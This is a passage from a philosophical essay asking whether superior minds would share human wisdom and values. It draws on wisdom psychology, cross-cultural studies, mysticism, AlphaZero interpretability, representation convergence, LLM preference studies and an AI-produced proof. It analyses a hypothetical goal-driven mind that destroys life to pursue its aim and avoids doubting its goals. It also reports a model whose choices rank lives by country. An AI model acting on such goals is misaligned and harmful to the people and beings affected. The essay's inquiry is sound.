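Anyone who hopes that all superior minds would be wise has to choose a definition, however, and both choices have a cost. If wisdom is only good judgement and knowing one's own limits, there is a decent case that superior minds would tend to have it, since they would often do badly without it. But the ring-making mind could be wise in this sense, and we would be no safer. If wisdom also requires good ends, we would be delighted to meet a wise superior mind, but we have lost the reason to expect one. The argument that minds need good judgement to succeed doesn't show that they need good ends.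 (Psychologists' definitions of wisdom divide over much the same point.)

*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) suggests a definition in between: intelligence is the ability to pursue a given goal efficiently, while wisdom includes asking whether the goal deserves to be pursued. This captures something important, since we would call a person foolish for never asking. But a mind has to judge its goal by some standard. The ring-maker might ask whether making rings conflicted with anything else it wanted, and whether it would still want rings if it knew exactly how it had come to want them. It could honestly answer no to the first question and yes to the second. In any case, *Architectural Wisdom* doesn't claim that intelligence brings wisdom, and treats wisdom as a separate layer that engineers would have to add.

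Another response is to expect wisdom from only some superior minds. Bostrom himself says that intelligent aliens from a social species might well feel loyalty to their group and resent free-riders, as we do, because evolution tends to produce such motives. Minds that people had brought up, or copied from human brains, might also have ends that we would recognise as good. This is a reasonable hope about some minds, but it doesn't follow from their being superior, and loyalty to one's own group has sometimes led humans to treat outsiders badly.

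The most promising suggestion is that humility and care for the truth might restrain what a mind does without settling what it wants. Suppose the ring-maker is about to dismantle a moon that has microbes on it. It values the new ring at 10 points. It also thinks there is a 10% chance that living things matter in themselves, in which case it would count destroying them as a loss of 200. The expected value of going ahead is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11, so it leaves the moon alone, although it still thinks that rings are probably all that matters. (Philosophers dispute whether anyone can put rival values on a single scale like this.)

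The restraint disappears if the mind is more confident. At a 1% chance, the sum is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 200 = 7.9, so the mind takes the moon apart. The restraint also requires the mind to doubt its goals, not only its beliefs about the world. Every finite mind has reason to doubt those beliefs, because it can't check everything, but a mind that doubted only them would survey the moon more carefully before taking it apart. It can doubt that it wants the right things only if it thinks there is something to be right about. Bostrom's argument about keeping one's goals even gives it a reason to avoid such doubts, since they would leave it with fewer rings.

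Caring about the truth has a more definite effect on human beings. People who do terrible things often tell themselves that their victims don't feel much, or deserve it, or would do the same to them. Someone who couldn't believe convenient falsehoods would lose these excuses and might behave better. But people need excuses because they already have some conscience, and the ring-maker, without one, could understand our suffering with complete accuracy and carry on.

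If there are moral truths, a mind that loved truth for its own sake would at least want to learn them, and it might be interested in our arguments about them. We could then discuss ethics with it, and each side might correct the other's mistakes. But it might still understand what morality requires without being moved to act on it, just as a historian can know when the code of duelling required a man to fight without ever considering a duel.

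## Whether wisdom and enlightenment are the same across human cultures

The code of duelling bound gentlemen in a few countries for a few centuries. If standards of wisdom are that local, they aren't universal among humans, let alone among all minds. The hopeful argument that shared universals would make advanced minds commensurable with ours assumes that people already have, at least in part, the forms of rationality and wisdom that a superior mind would have. A form that half of humanity lacks is therefore a poor candidate for such a universal.

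Agreement among humans is harder to interpret. People in many unrelated societies count in tens, probably because people have ten fingers. The Yuki of northern California counted in eights, using the spaces between their fingers. In our notation, their answer to seven plus five would be 14, meaning one eight and four ones, which equals our twelve. An intelligent octopus would have no special reason to count in tens, but the sum is the same whatever base is used.

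When people everywhere agree about wisdom, it could be because they have the same kind of brain, because their ancestors learned from one another, or because they all face a problem with only one good solution. Only the last explanation gives us much reason to expect other minds to agree too.

### What psychologists mean by wisdom

Psychologists who study wisdom have often measured different things under that name, and scores on their tests correlate only weakly. In July 2019 a group of them met in Toronto to agree on a common model, guided by a survey of other scientists in the field. Igor Grossmann of the University of Waterloo and nine colleagues published the model in *The Science of Wisdom in a Polarized World* (2020), which concludes that researchers mostly use "wisdom" to mean morally grounded metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking).

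The metacognitive part includes recognising the limits of one's knowledge, considering other viewpoints and adapting to the context. The moral part consists of three aims, which the notes to Grossmann's podcast interview *The Science of Wisdom* quote from the paper. They are a balance between one's own interests and other people's, the pursuit of truth, and an orientation toward shared humanity. The third would need some rewording to be a universal of all minds.

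Vervaeke was one of the model's ten authors, so its similarities to his own account of wisdom don't independently support that account. Agreement among researchers about how to use a word is also fairly weak evidence about minds, and this agreement was incomplete. The journal printed nine critical commentaries alongside the model. Kristjánsson, Fowers and colleagues (2021) report in *Phronesis (practical wisdom) as a type of contextual integrative thinking* that the critics mainly complained that the model neglected emotion and was vague about morality. Grossmann himself called the moral part "underspecified". Kristjánsson and colleagues would rather return to Aristotle's practical wisdom, in which good aims and well-trained emotions shape the decision from the start.

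In a survey of 135 scholars for the International Wisdom Summit (2021), almost half said that nobody can be wise without being moral, and about a sixth said that wisdom is enough to make someone moral. The organisers ran the survey only in English and warned that it didn't represent the whole field. But if the experts are this divided, a dictionary definition can't settle the earlier dilemma over whether wisdom requires good ends. Removing moral aims from the definition also creates a problem, because the remaining skills would suit a manipulator too, as Lees and Young (2020) point out in *A Theory of Wisdom Needs Theory of Mind*.

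Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Imagining and building wise machines* that wisdom is for dealing with intractable problems, which calculation can't solve. A problem may be intractable because it involves values that nobody can put on one scale, because nobody can list the possible outcomes, because the situation keeps changing, or because finding the best answer would take too much computation.

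People approach such problems with what Johnson and colleagues call object-level strategies, such as rules of thumb, stories about similar cases and formal procedures. These often conflict. "Look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" are both good advice, but you can't follow both at once. So people also need metacognitive strategies to find the information a rule requires, to choose between rules, and to notice when a rule has produced an absurd result. In one example from Johnson and colleagues, a leading cardiologist realises that a junior colleague knows a patient's history better than she does. She asks his opinion, considers whether it fits this unusual case, and adopts it.

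Johnson and colleagues attribute the object-level strategies to culture and experience, and metacognition to evolved mechanisms. Grossmann and Weststrate, in *Navigating the Unknown*, divide wisdom in a similar way, in which a culture supplies proverbs, heroes and maxims, and people use metacognition to choose among them. If they are right, proverbs should vary between societies much more than the ability to choose between proverbs does.

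An evolutionary explanation of wisdom doesn't show that other minds would share it, because a feature that humans share by descent may be limited to humans. What Johnson and colleagues say about the function of wisdom applies more widely. Any finite mind with several rules of thumb will sometimes find that they conflict, and will do better if it has some way to choose between them. This is a decent argument that self-monitoring and some awareness of one's own ignorance are convergent universals. But deferring to others and balancing their interests are useful only to a mind that has others to deal with. Johnson and colleagues suggest that concern for the common good may benefit even a selfish person who meets the same partners repeatedly or has a reputation to protect, but a mind that could ignore others would not have that incentive.

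### How people in different countries judge wisdom

If wisdom has a common part, people in different cultures might recognise it in the same individuals. Rudnev, Barrett and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions of wisdom perception across twelve countries on five continents*, tested this with 16 samples, which ranged from North American students to Zulu speakers in South Africa and Meitei speakers in India. Their table of samples adds up to 2,707 people, though their text gives 2,650. (The title also counts twelve countries and the methods section eleven.)

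Each participant thought about ten people facing a difficult choice with no clear right answer. The ten were a scientist, a doctor, a teacher, a politician, a religious person, a fair person, people aged 12, 45 and 75, and the participant. The researchers picked one of the ten as a reference and asked whether that person was more or less likely than each of the others to do 19 things, such as thinking logically or caring about others' feelings. This made up to 171 comparisons, which the researchers preferred to simple ratings because people in some cultures give higher ratings to everything. Participants then rated how wise each person was.

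The researchers then looked for traits that tended to go together, and found two groups. The first, which they called "reflective orientation", includes thinking before acting, thinking logically, controlling one's emotions and applying past experience. The second, "socio-emotional awareness", includes caring about others' feelings and recognising that one might be wrong. The same two groups appeared in all eight regions they compared, although the researchers had expected cultures to differ.

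Regions also agreed very closely on how reflective each of the ten people was, with an average correlation of 0.97 between regions, compared with 0.81 for socio-emotional awareness. In every region, participants rated people who seemed more reflective as wiser. Overall, they also gave higher wisdom ratings to people who seemed more socio-emotionally aware. But if two people seemed equally reflective, the more socio-emotionally aware one usually seemed slightly less wise, except among the most reflective. For example, participants thought the teacher was about as reflective as the scientist and more socio-emotionally aware, but they rated the scientist wiser.

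These results support the idea that wisdom is a common measure much more strongly than the idea that it brings shared values, because a cold and selfish planner could have the traits that people most agreed about.

The hope also relies on humility and on seeing other points of view, and the results for these are mixed. Participants put admitting that one might be wrong in the same group as caring about feelings, not in the group with thinking well. Considering someone else's perspective was one of three traits whose grouping varied between regions. In the Chinese sample it belonged with socio-emotional awareness and counted slightly against being reflective, while in the Indian samples it belonged with being reflective. This variation is a difficulty for the hope because the common model treats perspective-taking as central to wisdom.

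Rudnev and colleagues used convenience samples, made up of people they could easily reach. All the participants in Canada, the United States, Ecuador and Peru were university students. Women made up 71% of the Chinese sample and 24% of the Slovak one. To get groups large enough to analyse, the researchers combined Japan with South Korea, and also combined three language groups within South Africa, which could have hidden some differences. They drew the 19 traits mainly from existing theories, so a conception of wisdom that used none of those traits couldn't have appeared. They acknowledge that a standard questionnaire may make answers more alike, and conclude only that there are at least two dimensions.

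People can also agree about who seems wise and all be mistaken. Across the whole sample, participants rated women as very slightly less reflective than men, which is not good evidence that women are less wise. Doctors and scientists have prestige in all of these countries, partly because the same kinds of schools and hospitals have spread through them, so some of the agreement may come from cultures borrowing from one another.

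### Knowing and sorting

Philosophers have run a cleaner test on the concept of knowledge. Bob believes that his friend Jill drives an American car because she has driven a Buick for years. He doesn't know that someone stole the Buick and that Jill replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. The philosophers asked people whether Bob knows that Jill drives an American car or only believes it.

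Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich put this question to American students in *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions* (2001). Most students of Western background said that Bob only believes it, while most of those of East Asian or South Asian background said that he knows it. The result became famous as evidence that even the concept of knowledge depends on culture. But the two Asian groups had only about two dozen people each, and later researchers repeatedly failed to find the difference. Edouard Machery, Stich and a large team went on to test similar stories at 24 sites in 17 languages. In *The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia* (2017), they reported that people in very different cultures tend to deny that a luckily true belief is knowledge, though not all equally often. Stich had helped to make the original claim, which makes his part in overturning it more persuasive.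 (He and Machery also worked on the wisdom study.)

One possible reason for this agreement doesn't depend on human biology. The philosopher Edward Craig suggested that people need the concept of knowledge to pick out good informants. Someone who was right by luck this time may well be wrong next time, so it is useful to distinguish him from someone who knows. Any minds that relied on one another's reports would have the same need.

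Psychologists have also repeatedly found a difference in how people from different cultures reason. When asked which two of a monkey, a panda and a banana go together, Americans tend to choose the monkey and the panda, since both are animals. Chinese participants more often choose the monkey and the banana, since monkeys eat bananas. Li-Jun Ji, Zhiyong Zhang and Richard Nisbett found this in *Is It Culture or Is It Language?* (2004), and other researchers have found similar differences elsewhere. In 2014, Thomas Talhelm's team gave such tasks to 1,162 Han Chinese students, and those from rice-growing provinces chose more pairs like the monkey and the banana than those from wheat-growing provinces. The team thought the cause might be that rice farmers have to share water and labour with their neighbours, but other researchers dispute this.

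The groups differ in which connection they notice first, but each can see the other's when someone points it out. You probably understood both answers as soon as you read them. This weakens the argument that if people of the same species and country differ in what strikes them as relevant, a superior mind should differ from us much more.

### One enlightenment or several

People disagree about whether enlightenment is the same thing in different cultures. The novelist Aldous Huxley popularised the view that it is in *The Perennial Philosophy* (1945). He collected passages from Hindu, Buddhist, Taoist, Christian and Muslim mystics and argued that they had all discovered the same divine reality underlying the world and the self.

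The philosopher Walter Stace defended a more careful version in *Mysticism and Philosophy* (1960). He distinguished a mystic's experience from the mystic's interpretation of it. In his example, a visitor to Madame Tussauds tries to shake hands with a waxwork policeman, while a friend who sees much the same shape and colours takes it for wax. Stace thought that a Christian and a Hindu may similarly have the same experience, which the Christian describes as union with God and the Hindu as identity with Brahman, the ultimate reality. He found a common core in mystics' reports, above all an awareness of unity without any ordinary thoughts or perceptions. Mystics also commonly say that the experience was outside time and space, blissful, paradoxical and beyond words.

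Steven Katz rejected this in "Language, Epistemology, and Mysticism" (1978). He held that no experience is free of the concepts a person brings to it. In his view, years of study and practice teach a Hindu mystic what to expect and what to look for, so the experience itself is Hindu, rather than a neutral experience that he later describes in Hindu terms. Jewish mystics, for instance, generally reported clinging closely to God without becoming identical with him, as their tradition had taught them they would. Katz also thought that Stace's list proved very little, because two experiences described only as paradoxical and beyond words might have almost nothing in common.

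Katz was right about the list, but his main principle supports a weaker conclusion than he wanted. Upbringing can shape an experience without determining all of it. Two people brought up on different food will taste a chilli differently, and one may enjoy it while the other doesn't, but both will find it hot. Robert Forman also objected in the 1990s that some meditators report being awake with no thoughts, images or feelings, and that such a state, if it exists, has no content for a tradition to shape. Katz could reply that meditators report the state from memory, and that they remember it in the words they have learned.

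Alex Gamma and Thomas Metzinger studied such experiences on a much larger scale in *The Minimal Phenomenal Experience Questionnaire* (2021). They asked meditators 92 questions about experiences of "pure awareness", in five European languages, and got 3,627 responses, of which 1,403 were usable. The median age was 52, and 77% meditated regularly. They then grouped questions whose answers tended to vary together, much as Rudnev and colleagues did with traits. They settled on twelve factors, including "Peace, Bliss and Silence", "Wakeful Presence", "Luminosity" and "Emptiness and Non-egoic Self-awareness". Together these accounted for 44% of the variation in the answers.

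This is the most detailed map of these experiences so far, but it can't decide between Stace and Katz. A factor describes a way in which people's answers differ. If every meditator had given exactly the same answer to some question, that question would be good evidence of a common core, but it wouldn't contribute to any factor. The sample is also narrow. About 95% of participants answered in German or English, and the commonest techniques were vipassana (44%) and Zen (35%), which are both Buddhist. Katz could fairly say that they belong to one tradition, that of modern Western meditation, with its own books and its own ideas about pure awareness. (AI systems can produce the same vocabulary, having learned from those books.)

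Even if the experiences were the same everywhere, they would not amount to enlightenment in the sense of lasting freedom from self-deception. An hour of pure awareness might leave someone as vain as before. The traditions also disagree about what the enlightened person has understood. In the Hindu school of Advaita Vedanta, he realises that his true self is identical with Brahman, while most Buddhists say he realises that there is no such self. If both claims are meant literally, a sage of either tradition is still deceived, by the other's standards, about what enlightenment is supposed to reveal.

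One could answer that the two sages' doctrines matter less than what both have stopped doing, such as clinging to status or fearing for themselves. Shanahan's post-reflective mind, which no longer worries about metaphysics, would fit this description. This is probably the best argument for a common enlightenment, but release from self-concern might be shared only by creatures that evolution made self-concerned. Metzinger hypothesizes that pure awareness is the brain's representation of its own wakefulness, which depends on a brainstem system that all humans have, whatever their religion. If he is right, Stace's common core could be real but give us no evidence about a mind without a brainstem.

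### Sewing a quilt

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to look for one truth that all these traditions approach. The American pragmatist Richard Rorty compared moral progress to "sewing together a very large, elaborate, polychrome quilt" rather than to seeing something true and deep more clearly. On his view, people make progress by finding ways for different groups to live together, without having to discover what human nature or reason requires.

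*Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) applies Rorty's idea to artificial intelligence. Leibo and colleagues think much writing on AI safety assumes an "Axiom of Rational Convergence", which says rational agents with enough time and information, and without bias or coercion, would end up with the same beliefs, values and plans. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines. Mathematicians can replace that axiom and get a different but consistent geometry, and Leibo and colleagues think we can similarly build a theory of AI safety without assuming convergence.

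Their main evidence is that many disagreements survive education, information and time to think. For example, people disagree about whether a fair division is equal or depends on need, effort or rank. Experiments support their view that ideas of fairness vary widely. Joseph Henrich's team had people in 15 small-scale societies play a game in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money, among the Machiguenga of Peru, to more than half, among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia.

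Leibo and colleagues apply the same point to reasoning. Communities differ over whether an argument should rest on repeatable experiments, logical deduction, a sacred text or the word of elders, and Leibo and colleagues regard these standards as norms that vary like any others. They therefore refuse to assume convergence on any kind of question, including questions of fact. This directly challenges the hopeful argument, which requires some standards of reasoning that don't depend on where one grew up.

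In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), the Scottish philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre agreed that there is no neutral standpoint, because standards of good reasoning belong to traditions, such as Aristotle's, Augustine's or that of the Scottish Enlightenment. But he denied that all traditions are equally good, because a tradition can fail by its own standards. It may enter what he called an epistemological crisis, in which it stops making progress on its own questions and each attempt to repair it produces new contradictions.

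A rival tradition can then defeat the one in crisis by solving the problem and explaining why the older tradition was bound to get stuck. Adherents of the older tradition can recognise the defeat without first accepting the rival's standards. MacIntyre thought Galileo and Newton defeated medieval physics in this way. To recognise such a defeat, though, someone has to learn the rival tradition as what he called a "second first language", by living in it as a child does. He admired Thomas Aquinas for learning the traditions of both Augustine and Aristotle this way. Such learning is a more demanding version of what Kuhn did with Aristotle's physics.

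### What rivals have in common

Universalists can accept most of these observations, and the comparison with geometry helps their case. Mathematicians who reject Euclid's parallel axiom keep most of his other axioms and use the same logic. In 1868 Eugenio Beltrami showed how to use Euclidean geometry to build a model of hyperbolic geometry, in which a line has many parallels through a given point. Anyone who trusts Euclid can therefore check every hyperbolic theorem. Two communities related in this way would always disagree about parallels, yet they would be about as commensurable as any two communities could be.

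Leibo and colleagues say that courts, legislatures and habits of compromise allow people with opposed values to live together, but these institutions also depend on a common measure. Two parties can't negotiate unless each has some idea of what the other wants and would accept, and a judge can't settle a dispute that she can't understand. The institutions are therefore good evidence that people can be commensurable in practice, in that they can understand and deal with one another, while disagreeing about nearly everything that matters to them. Leibo and colleagues also accept that better information can resolve some disagreements, which is sensible but hard to reconcile with treating standards of evidence as just more local norms.

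Differences in standards of reasoning may also be shallower than they look. In the early 1930s the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria told unschooled villagers in Uzbekistan that all bears in the far north are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there are. Many wouldn't answer, saying that they had never been there and didn't talk about things they hadn't seen. Luria concluded that they didn't reason from premises as schooled people do. But the villagers were refusing to rely on a stranger's word, not drawing the wrong conclusion from it. Sylvia Scribner, who reviewed later studies of this kind in 1977, found that people who gave such answers generally reasoned well from the premises they did accept, which suggests that their logic was much the same as that of schooled people.

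MacIntyre's account of how traditions are defeated also relies on something all traditions share. A tradition can fail by its own standards only if its members are bothered by contradicting themselves and want answers to their own questions. He could reply that these traits are part of what it is to be a tradition of enquiry. Universalists would welcome this reply, since it implies that any mind that enquires has these traits too.

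Pluralists can still say that what cultures share is so little that it would rarely settle an important question, and that even this much comes from members of one species who have traded, fought and married one another for thousands of years. Rorty might add that no such ties yet exist between us and a superior mind. MacIntyre's method would also be hard to use here, because it depends on someone who can think within both traditions. Aquinas could do this because both of his traditions were made by humans. If no human could learn to think as a superior mind does, that mind would have to learn our tradition instead. It could then show us where we had gone wrong by our own standards, and we could check what it told us, but we could not show it where it had gone wrong by its standards.

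## What existing AI systems show about convergence with human thought

Language models have learned our traditions, or at least the written parts. This makes them easy to talk to but poor evidence about minds in general. If two students hand in the same unusual answer, we want to know whether one copied before we conclude anything from it. When a language model recommends Occam's razor or quotes the Buddha, we can't tell from its writing whether it does so because any capable mind would come to value such things or because it read about them many thousands of times.

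The best evidence of convergence comes from systems that learned with little help from people. Few such systems exist, and they tend to be good at only one thing.

### Chess without human games

AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself. It started with the rules and a neural network with random settings, and its training used no human games. For each position, the network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search procedure uses those suggestions to explore continuations. AlphaZero came to play far better than any human.

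In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked inside AlphaZero's network for human chess concepts, such as being in check or having a pair of bishops. For each concept, they recorded the network's internal activity on up to 100,000 positions and tested whether a weighted sum of that activity could predict the concept on new positions. This worked at least partly for many concepts. The same method did much worse on the network before training, so AlphaZero must have developed these distinctions by playing. Accuracy often stayed low for the first 32,000 of a million training steps and then rose quickly.

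AlphaZero developed some human chess concepts without human games to copy. But people invented chess and gave AlphaZero the same goal as a human player, so, unlike the bee and the bat, AlphaZero and a grandmaster need the same things in the game.

The resemblance also didn't always keep growing. McGrath and colleagues compared AlphaZero's network with Stockfish, a chess engine whose programmers had written human ideas into it. Stockfish's measure of threats became easier to read off the network during training, then harder again as AlphaZero got stronger. Its measure of piece value also became harder to read off the later layers. This looks like a small example of what Minsky conceded, that his arguments for convergence might apply only to the early stages of a mind's development.

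In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could learn chess concepts that AlphaZero used but humans lacked. They tried to find such concepts and teach them to four grandmasters, all of whom had held world championship titles.

They treated a concept as a direction *v* in the network's internal space. AlphaZero's search prefers one line of play to its alternatives, so they looked for the simplest direction along which the preferred line always scores at least as high as a rejected one. In symbols, they minimised

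‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ for every move *t*,

where *z*ₜ⁺ and *z*ₜ⁻ are the network's activity at move *t* in the preferred and rejected lines. (They reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something.) Minimising the first quantity, the sum of the sizes of *v*'s entries, leaves most of the entries at zero.

Most directions found this way represent concepts that are useless or familiar, so the researchers filtered them. They first trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified each concept, and kept the concept only if that version learned from it. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because they could reconstruct those concepts from human games about as well as from AlphaZero's.

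Each grandmaster tried some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or explained the concepts to them. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. One grandmaster went from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, while the one who started best improved only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

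In one puzzle, a grandmaster wants to put his bishop on a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first attacks with the bishop, lets a pawn chase it away, and only then retreats to the grandmaster's square. This seemingly wasted move draws the pawn forward, which weakens the black king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still come out better, whereas without the pawn's advance White would be losing.

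Four players is a small sample, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. The players may also have just learned to look for odd moves. The researchers checked for something like this with the student networks, by training some of them on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but had no comparison group of grandmasters. The grandmasters were also shown only concepts that a weaker version of AlphaZero had already learned, so we can't tell from the experiment whether AlphaZero has others that nobody could learn.

 

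Still, the result counts against Conitzer's comparison with ants, because the grandmasters picked up at least part of several strange ideas from a few examples, without words. Schut and colleagues could describe one concept only as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and they warned that any label would oversimplify. This is commensurability in the sense of translation, of the harder kind that Kuhn achieved with Aristotle. It also shows that people may be able to learn a concept that has no adequate description, the kind that *Xeno-Interpretability* looks for. The result applies to minds that learn without human records but whose goal we know. If nobody had known that AlphaZero's goal was to win, its bishop moves would have been much harder to learn from.

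### Pictures and captions

Outside games, almost every capable AI system has learned from people, but researchers can compare systems that learned from different kinds of human record. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, pictures and texts are the shadows, and the networks are supposed to recover the world behind them.

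Researchers can measure the similarity of a vision model and a language model with 1,000 captioned pictures. The vision model represents each picture as a point in a space, and the language model does the same with each caption in its own space. For a picture of a lighthouse, the researchers list the ten pictures nearest to it in the vision model's space and the ten captions nearest to its caption in the language model's space. If two of those captions belong to pictures on the first list, the lighthouse scores 0.2. The similarity of the two models is the average score over all the pictures. Two unrelated models would score about 10/999, or 0.01.

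Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the ones that did well on a wide range of visual tasks were more alike than the ones that did badly. They also found that language models that were better at predicting text matched the vision models more closely, even though they had learned only from text. They suggest the sort of mechanism that a convergent universal needs, in which models that take on more tasks have fewer ways to differ because fewer representations are good for many tasks than for a few.

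However, the scores between language and vision reached only about 0.16 out of 1, which is well above chance but leaves most neighbours unmatched. Huh and colleagues also point out that different senses pick up different information, which may prevent full convergence. Touch, for example, can reveal a thing's shape but not its colour.

Later researchers asked whether some of the similarity came from how it was measured. According to Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, bigger networks can look more alike even when they have nothing in common. Some measures compare the whole arrangement of points at once, and they give two unrelated networks a score that grows roughly in proportion to the networks' width divided by the number of samples. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best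 match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs to compare and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the deeper networks have more chances of a lucky match.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by repeatedly shuffling the pairs, so that the lighthouse might go with a caption about a cake, and measuring the similarity each time. They counted only the similarity beyond what shuffling produced. After this correction, the growing similarity in overall arrangement largely disappeared. The models' representations still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were.

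This correction is disputed. *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) argues that correcting for the choice of the best layer can by itself remove a trend, so whether models converge overall remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the rival measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast between them hard to interpret. Agreement about neighbours has held up best so far, but *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues that the link between a model's ability and its similarity to other models appears only when similarity is measured by neighbours.

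*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which covers language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, reports the most discouraging result for the hypothesis. On one common measure of overall arrangement, training made the networks less alike. Networks with random settings scored 0.864 for similarity to one another, and trained networks scored 0.612. The similarity that remained was mostly in the layers that take in the question, and it was strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. Gröger and colleagues found that this measure is inflated, so the exact numbers may not mean much, but the result shows that a high score is weak evidence of shared thought.

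Even a perfect similarity score between two models would not settle what they represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this with what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Two networks might both group pictures of boats together because they recognise boats, or because they recognise large areas of blue. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models are alike but rejects the Platonic explanation that their representations are converging on the probabilities of events in the world. It argues that this is impossible because those probabilities aren't a representation.

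Nearly all of this evidence comes from comparing models with other models. To link models to human thought, Huh and colleagues rely on studies that find some similarity between networks and brain activity, but they discuss these studies only briefly, as *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) observes. Human choices also shape the images used to train vision models, since people decide what to photograph and usually put it in the middle of the frame. Training on images that nobody chose or framed, such as ten million taken at random on the sea floor, would be a better test.

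If two minds really agree about which things are similar, an interpreter could start translating from the things both group in the same way. The agreement supports this mainly for minds trained on human records. The same may be true of minds with senses like ours in the same surroundings, but nobody has shown this.

### Stated preferences

How a mind sorts pictures doesn't tell us what it wants. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and found that assigning each outcome a number could explain the choices. The fit was better for more capable models.

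An agent that chose at random would have circular preferences among three outcomes a quarter of the time, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, or the reverse. This is because two of the eight possible ways to make the three pairwise choices are circular. Mazeika and colleagues put the rate below 1% in the largest models, and concluded that the models had developed value systems of their own. Some of these values were unattractive. For example, one model's choices implied that lives in some countries were worth more than lives in others, which its makers presumably never intended.

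Critics have questioned whether such choices reveal preferences. The models had to pick one outcome or the other, so a model with no preference would still appear to have one. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reported in 2025 that language models' answers to questions about cultural values can change greatly with the question's format. A model may also act differently when carrying out a task than it says it would.

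Training on human text makes the consistency of a model's stated preferences harder to interpret. A good historian could fill in a long questionnaire as Napoleon and give consistent answers without wanting what Napoleon wanted. A more capable model can better predict which outcomes people prefer, so we'd expect its answers to be more consistent whether or not it has preferences of its own.

If the preferences are real and stable, they make it easier to appeal to the model's interests, because we would know what to offer it and what to warn it about. This evidence covers only minds trained on human records, and it does not suggest that those minds share our values. The axioms of expected utility do not specify an agent's goals, and the choices about lives show how bad a coherent set of goals can be.

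### A proof that people can check

The distant mind that sends us proofs now has a rough counterpart on earth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that an internal system had solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time, and according to the system's proof, it can.

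According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours. Another model then spent 17 hours rewriting the proof in Lean, a language in which a small central program checks that every step follows by fixed rules. People can therefore accept the proof without understanding it or trusting the machine that wrote it, but someone still has to understand the formal statement to confirm that it means the same as the original problem.

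When OpenAI announced the proof, no outside group had verified it and the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, had not accepted it. Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct but had learned very little from its 166 pages. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to get any human understanding out of the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought it could help the field after serious rewriting. The Clay Institute's rules require a published proof and at least two years of scrutiny, so it can't rule before autumn 2028.

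This is the clearest case so far of assessment without much understanding, because we can check the result but no individual could follow all the work behind it. The agents produced roughly 130 billion tokens, or pieces of words, while working on the problem. Someone reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need more than 700 years to read them all.

The training data also matters less here than in the other cases, because a proof is valid whoever wrote it. But OpenAI's system got its notation and its goal from us, and we couldn't count on a mind from another solar system to use a notation like Lean or to care about a problem we had set.

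It is too early to say whether the proof contains ideas that are hard for humans or is just badly written. Human mathematicians were already getting close to a solution, which suggests that the ideas are within their reach. If they can rewrite the proof as a series of lemmas that a graduate student could learn, they will have translated it into terms humans can understand as well as assessed it.

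### Conversations that turn spiritual

Vervaeke hoped that machines might work out how to become enlightened, and a finding Anthropic reported in May 2025 could look like a beginning. When its researchers let two copies of its model Claude talk to each other with no particular task, the conversations kept reaching what Anthropic called a "spiritual bliss" state. In the Asterisk interview *Claude Finds God*, a researcher recalled that the conversations turned almost immediately to consciousness and philosophy, then to spirals of gratitude, before reaching this state. The models exchanged Sanskrit words, emojis and blank messages that stood for silence.

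*'Spiritual bliss' attractor state*, a forum post, says the state appears in about 100% of open-ended conversations. Anthropic reported more cautiously that most of them had reached themes such as cosmic unity by 30 turns. When it gave the models tasks, some of them harmful, about 13% of conversations did so within 50 turns. Kyle Fish, who studies AI welfare at Anthropic, told Luisa Rodriguez that it happened across different experiments and even in conversations that began with hostility.

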